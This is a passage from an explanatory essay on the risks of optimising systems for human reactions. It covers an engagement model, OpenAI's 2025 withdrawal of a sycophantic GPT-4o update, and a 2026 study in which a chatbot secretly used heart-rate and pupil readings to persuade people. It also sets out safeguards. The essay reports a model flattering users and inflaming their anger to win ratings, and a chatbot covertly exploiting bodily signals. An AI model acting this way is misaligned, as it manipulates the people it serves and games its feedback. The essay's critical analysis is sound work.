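In the model, a person looks at items one at a time, and her impulsive side reacts first. With probability *p*, an item hooks her and she moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. While she is interested, each item is worth *v* to her reflective side on average, and after each one she remains interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Her expected benefit *S* and the expected number of items *T* are

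S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when she has had enough but keeps scrolling. Her reflective side anticipates this, so she doesn't visit if *S* would be negative.

Suppose each item is worth 2 and costs 1, and *q* is 0.8, so she stays interested for five items on average. The company then makes its items harder to resist without making them better.

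| Chance that an item hooks her | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees engagement rise from five items to nine, and then she deletes her account. In the last row, she would have scrolled through more than five items she didn't want, which would have left her worse off even counting what she gained from the rest.

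The company could also have reached nine items by making content that holds her interest for longer. If *q* rises to 8/9 and nothing hooks her, she views nine items and the benefit is 9. The session is the same length in both cases, but she gains nine times as much when the content is better at holding her interest.

This result is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. They do not think everything hard to resist is bad. If the most compelling items are also better, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

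If the person looks bored once she has had enough, the company could use a camera to tell which kind of nine-item session she is having. But if the company then rewards its software for making her look interested, the software can do that with a sudden bang or a shocking picture, and the camera will no longer distinguish the two kinds of session.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

Ratings have a similar problem to clicks, even though people give them on purpose, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

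OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says that in this update OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The update also adjusted the model's personality, so the statement doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

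Training a chatbot on user ratings could lead it to flatter people. For example, someone who is furious with her sister might ask for help with a message. The chatbot tells her that she is right and makes the message harsher. She feels better, clicks thumbs-up, sends it and regrets it by the weekend. A thumbs-up normally marks a helpful answer, but here it reflects her pleasure at being told she is right. A camera trained on her face wouldn't have caught the mistake, because she really was pleased.

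### From clicks to heartbeats

Facebook counted emoji, comments and shares, Twitter predicted what people would do on the site, and OpenAI used ratings. These cases show what can happen when a company optimises a human reaction, but none of the systems measured anyone's body, so they don't show that the same would happen with heart rates.

Some of Facebook's trouble probably wouldn't carry over to a home robot that reads bodily signals. These signals should be harder to game, because few people can make their hearts race on demand, whereas anyone can type a full stop to push a post up a feed. Much of Facebook's trouble also came from publishers and politicians competing for points, which a robot at home doesn't face.

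Bodily signals could be worse in other ways. A user who dislikes what a feed does to her can stop clicking on angry posts, but she can't stop her pupils from widening when she sees them. Sensors also record continuously, so a company that gets one thumbs-up a week from a user could get thousands of pupil measurements in a few minutes and use them to learn what provokes her.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about bodily signals. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by then. The chatbot argued against an opinion the participant held on a subject such as education or social media.

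In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last exchange, along with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing any of this. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot could read their signals, and they had one more conversation of each kind.

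While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had their signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). Opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further with sensing on a seven-point scale, though the plausible range was from almost nothing to about one point.

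After the announcement, participants found the chatbot less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But the researchers found no clear sign that the effect on opinions had weakened. People may have become more critical of the chatbot without becoming harder to persuade. One participant knew the chatbot was using their signals but still couldn't tell how. Since the announcement always came halfway through, tiredness or practice may explain some of the change.

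The biggest gap in the study is that the signals always came with extra instructions. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both the signals and an instruction to use them, in 15% when it had only the instruction, and in 3% when it had only the signals. So the chatbot needed readings to adapt to, but invented ones might have worked as well as real ones. Giving some participants' chatbots another person's heart rate would have tested this. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. Perhaps it persuaded people by being more assertive, and the pupil data helped little.

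The chatbot was not trying to change anyone's heart rate, either. It got no reward for a faster pulse, and used the readings to help it win an argument. This danger differs from that of the photographs at dinner, and designers could overlook it if they worried only about what the system was maximising.

### What safeguards can do

Designers could use a signal only to prompt a question, and let the person's answer decide what the system does. This removes most of the incentive to make people smile just to improve the signal. But a system rewarded for favourable answers may still learn to ask when people are most likely to give them. A guest, for example, will probably describe an evening more favourably during her third glass of wine than on the train home. Designers could avoid this by fixing the time of the question in advance.

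Keeping signals out of the reward would help more than any other single measure, because the system would then earn no reward from the photographs or the wine. But Wei and colleagues' chatbot shows that a system can use a signal against someone without being rewarded for it. Designers would also have to restrict how systems use the signals. For example, they could allow a car to slow down for a frightened passenger but not to sell her insurance.

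A signal that is left out of a system's reward can still shape the system through its designers' decisions. If a company tests ten versions of a system and releases the one whose users smile most, it has selected for smiles even though no version was rewarded for them. Facebook's managers used their engagement measure, "meaningful social interactions", in this way. In 2020, according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch a change meant to curb false and divisive posts if it materially reduced that measure.

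If designers do include a signal in the reward, they can limit how much it counts, but the limit can fail. To make a harmful post less visible, Facebook's software could cut the post's score in half. A typical post scored a few hundred, but Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 a data scientist discovered scores had no upper limit and could reach a billion for a few posts. Cutting a score of a billion in half still left it high enough to put the post at the top of the feed.

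A small weight per smile has the same weakness. Suppose the dinner system's reward is the guests' later rating out of 10 plus 0.1 for each smile. A good evening with a rating of 8 and 16 smiles scores 9.6. A dull one with a rating of 3 scores 13 if a photographer gets the guests to smile 100 times. If the total added by smiles is capped at one point, the scores are 9 and 4. Smiles can then affect the system's choice between two evenings only if the guests' ratings are within a point of each other.

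That calculation depends on the later rating, and checking a signal against what people later endorse is also useful on its own. If smiles rise from 16 to 30 while ratings fall from 8 to 3, smiles have stopped measuring enjoyment and the system should stop using them. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction is a step toward this kind of check. But later answers are slow to arrive, and many people won't give them. A system that has flattered someone for a year may also have changed what she endorses. To detect that, a company would need to compare her with similar people who had used a version that didn't adapt to them.

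Consent matters because people can't object to sensing they don't know about. The participant who couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing shows that a tick-box at the start isn't enough. Wei and colleagues recommend that the system always show when it is using sensed data, keep a log that outsiders can check, and offer a mode without sensing. That mode would remove both the data and the instructions to adapt, but keep the rest of the service. Consent protects people less when it is hard to refuse, as it would be for an employee whose manager had bought the system.

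Telling people also makes the signals less natural. The museum visitors moved their mouths more once they thought their faces would teach Mario, and a guest who knows about the camera may compose her face before each bite. A designer who wants accurate readings therefore has a reason not to tell them. It would be better to accept the loss of accuracy, because a signal that is reliable only while people don't know about it is a poor basis for a system meant to serve them.

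### Ratings and words can be gamed too

Supporters of emotional signals can point out that none of the companies' failures involved sensors that read emotion. OpenAI's model learned to flatter from ratings that people gave deliberately. The interactions Facebook valued most were written comments, and users told Twitter's auditors that they wanted tweets attacking the other side. If optimisation spoils every signal, it is unfair to single out faces and heartbeats, and a company that ignored them would just optimise harder for what people say.

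Bodily signals might even make what people say more trustworthy. A bored reader may still give a polite thumbs-up to a chatbot that pads its answers to seem thorough, but her face could reveal her boredom. Gaming both measures is harder than gaming one, because the chatbot would have to find answers that people rate highly and also enjoy.

This is a good argument for collecting the signal, but a weaker one for rewarding a system for it. A reader's bored expression is useful because no system has been trained to change it. Once the expression counts towards the reward, the chatbot can learn to keep the reader amused while padding its answers, which makes both the expression and the ratings less reliable. A company can get most of the benefit by keeping expressions out of the reward and checking them occasionally to see whether the ratings still mean what they used to.

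Words also let people correct an earlier judgment and explain why, however easy words are to fake. The woman who sent the harsh message can later say that the chatbot gave her bad advice and explain what was wrong with it, whereas someone else has to interpret her pulse. Asking her again at the weekend would have helped. Adding a sensor would only have made the system more confident, because her rating, words and face all agreed when she clicked thumbs-up.
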